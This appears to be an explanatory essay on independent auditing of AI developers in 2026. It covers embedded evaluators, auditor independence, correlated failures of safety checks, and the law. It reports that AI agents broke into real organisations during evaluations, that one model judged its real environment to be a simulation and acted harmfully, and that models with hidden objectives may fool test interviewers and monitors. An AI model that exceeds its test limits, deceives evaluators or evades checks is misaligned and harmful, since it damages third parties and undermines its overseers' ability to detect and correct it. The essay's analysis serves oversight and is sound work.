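Developers have reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. Privacy and export laws also restrict what companies may share.

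Other industries have ways to share secrets while limiting their misuse. During merger talks, for example, a "clean team" can read a rival's secrets because its members take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an unfair advantage. To protect an AI developer's secrets, auditors could work at its offices, on its computers, and face legal penalties for leaks.

These measures protect secrets during the audit, but they don't settle what the auditor can publish. In November 2026, after about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated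 the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

His concern is plausible, since competitors would read such a road map. But that information is also important evidence about the risk, and the public now has to trust METR's estimate without seeing everything it is based on. Even so, METR found an understatement that nobody could have found from the public report alone.

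### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge and promised them "employee-like access".

By 15 October, six METR employees had desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the design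 because evaluators may also work with its competitors, although it generally tries to share such details when the need is strong enough.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three access tiers investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

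OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is spending six weeks assessing the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

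Assessors get less access than OpenAI's employees do. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

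The rules on publication may matter more. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes these terms and welcomes the work, but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

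Employees may also be reluctant to talk to assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, colleagues who heard about the dismissals have a new reason to say less to an assessor.

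METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3. OpenAI's projects include some of what AAL-2 requires, but each covers a narrower question. Neither company has given evaluators the authority to examine anything they choose.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for income may worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh, even when its payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the companies they examine, keep auditing separate from consulting, and avoid relying on any one client.

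In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. That limit is hard to meet with so few AI developers to audit. A firm that audited only six, each paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. The firm could take on other kinds of clients, or regulators could accept a higher limit, but Brundage and colleagues would prefer a system in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly.

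METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. But it still depends on the goodwill of AI companies for access to their models, which they let it use for free.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer ties to Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture wouldn't meet that standard. Its evaluators may still do careful work, but a favourable report from them should carry less weight than one from a group that has no other business with Anthropic.

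### Checks that fail together

A second auditor may compensate for the weaknesses of the first, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of systems with a hidden objective. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

But suppose the second check misses 70% of the systems that the first one missed, because the same features make them hard to detect. The share that both miss is then

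0.20 × 0.70 = 14%.

The second check has reduced the misses by less than a third, although it catches 80% of hidden objectives when used alone.

Researchers can measure this overlap in auditing games. If two checks each miss 20 of 100 models with planted objectives, researchers can count how many models both miss. About four would suggest that the errors are independent, while 14 would suggest that the checks share a weakness. Publishing only each check's overall success rate hides this difference.

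The question is central to *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan by Anthropic's Samuel Bowman, who judged the three planted saboteurs in the company's auditing game. *Putting up Bumpers* compares safety checks to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman doesn't expect researchers to understand alignment well enough in time to know in advance that a training method will work. He proposes that developers build about half a dozen "largely-independent" checks, including interviews, interpretability and monitoring after release. If a check found a warning sign, the developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.

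With six checks that each miss 20%, independence would make the plan extremely effective. All six would miss a given misaligned system only 0.2⁶ of the time, or about once in 16,000. If each check after the first misses 70% of what all the earlier ones missed, the figure is

0.20 × 0.70⁵ ≈ 3.4%,

or about one in 30. Repeated attempts make this worse. If ten successive versions are all misaligned, the chance that at least one passes every check is about 29%, assuming that the result for one version doesn't affect the next.

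Bowman recognises this danger. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might safely repeat the cycle thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repeats could be too many. He also wants researchers who know all the checks to try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they can't try every kind of misaligned model. He expects the approach to become less reliable once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

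Checks are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different kinds of evidence. A model that recognises tests might fool two interviewers in the same way, so a developer would gain more by combining an interview with a search of the training data and a review of real use. However, varied checks produce more false positives in total, and somebody has to investigate them. If six independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless systems, at least one will flag a harmless system about 26% of the time.

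Shared errors are a particular concern when AI systems review other AI systems. A reviewer built from the same model as the system it examines learned from much of the same data and may overlook the same faults. Even a reviewer from another company may find the same kinds of bad work convincing.

Auditors already depend on AI reviewers because there is too much material for people to read. In 2026, researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to their own AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these agents was often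 wrong or overconfident.

A person checking an AI reviewer should read a random sample of what it passed as well as what it flagged. Otherwise, errors the reviewer shares with the system it examines will stay hidden. If careful readers find no problems in 300 passed transcripts, they can be 95% confident that the reviewer has overlooked problems in at most about 1% of the transcripts it passed. That limit applies only to problems the readers can recognise.

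### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Real incidents test the whole arrangement, because they show how long a problem can last before anybody notices it and tells the people affected.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during evaluations | From April | Late July | 30 July, to the public |
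| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public |
| OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government |

Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says the company began reviewing its old evaluation records after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The earliest breach had therefore gone unnoticed for at least 82 days, although the evidence was in those records the whole time. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the breaches and published an account in less than ten days.

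OpenAI took 84 days to discover the Medicare access and report it to the government. Discovery took 44 to 74 days, depending on which day in August it happened, and reporting took another 10 to 40 days.

An audit of a finished product would probably have missed Anthropic's breaches, because they happened during testing. An embedded evaluator who read only a small sample of the records could have missed them too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found breaches in six, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Finding something this rare requires software that searches every record, so the quality of AI reviewers matters here too.

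Anthropic couldn't count on the victims to raise the alarm either. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. It also reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations that week, but The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says one still hadn't heard from Anthropic when the company published its account. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

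Outside testers need oversight too, especially when they work with models whose safeguards the developer has deliberately weakened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in running the evaluations, left the test environment connected to the internet. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

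One of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, noticed signs that it was on the real internet but took a system date in 2026 as proof that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later recreated the situation with two newer models. These models took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. METR is now also investigating the original incidents.

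### Duties and promises

As of December 2026, the embedded evaluators in the United States work at the companies' invitation. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its four assessments as part of meeting this pledge, so the accord may have had some effect. But it doesn't specify how much an auditor must be allowed to see, and a company could cut an audit short, in breach of its pledge, without breaking the law.

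California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both deadlines run from discovery, so neither would have made OpenAI discover the Medicare access sooner. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, it covers loss of control that causes death or injury, so an agent that merely got into a government website might not count.

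Two other California proposals concern auditors. Early versions of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as proposed the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registration would help a school check who had audited Ana's tutor. But neither proposal, in those versions, would require developers to have an audit.

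Courts can act after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not show a voluntary evaluator, though usually long after the event.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever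 is higher.

A separate Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign agree to use qualified independent evaluators in many cases. They don't have to use them if they show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Because so few auditors are available, developers may be able to use the second exception often.
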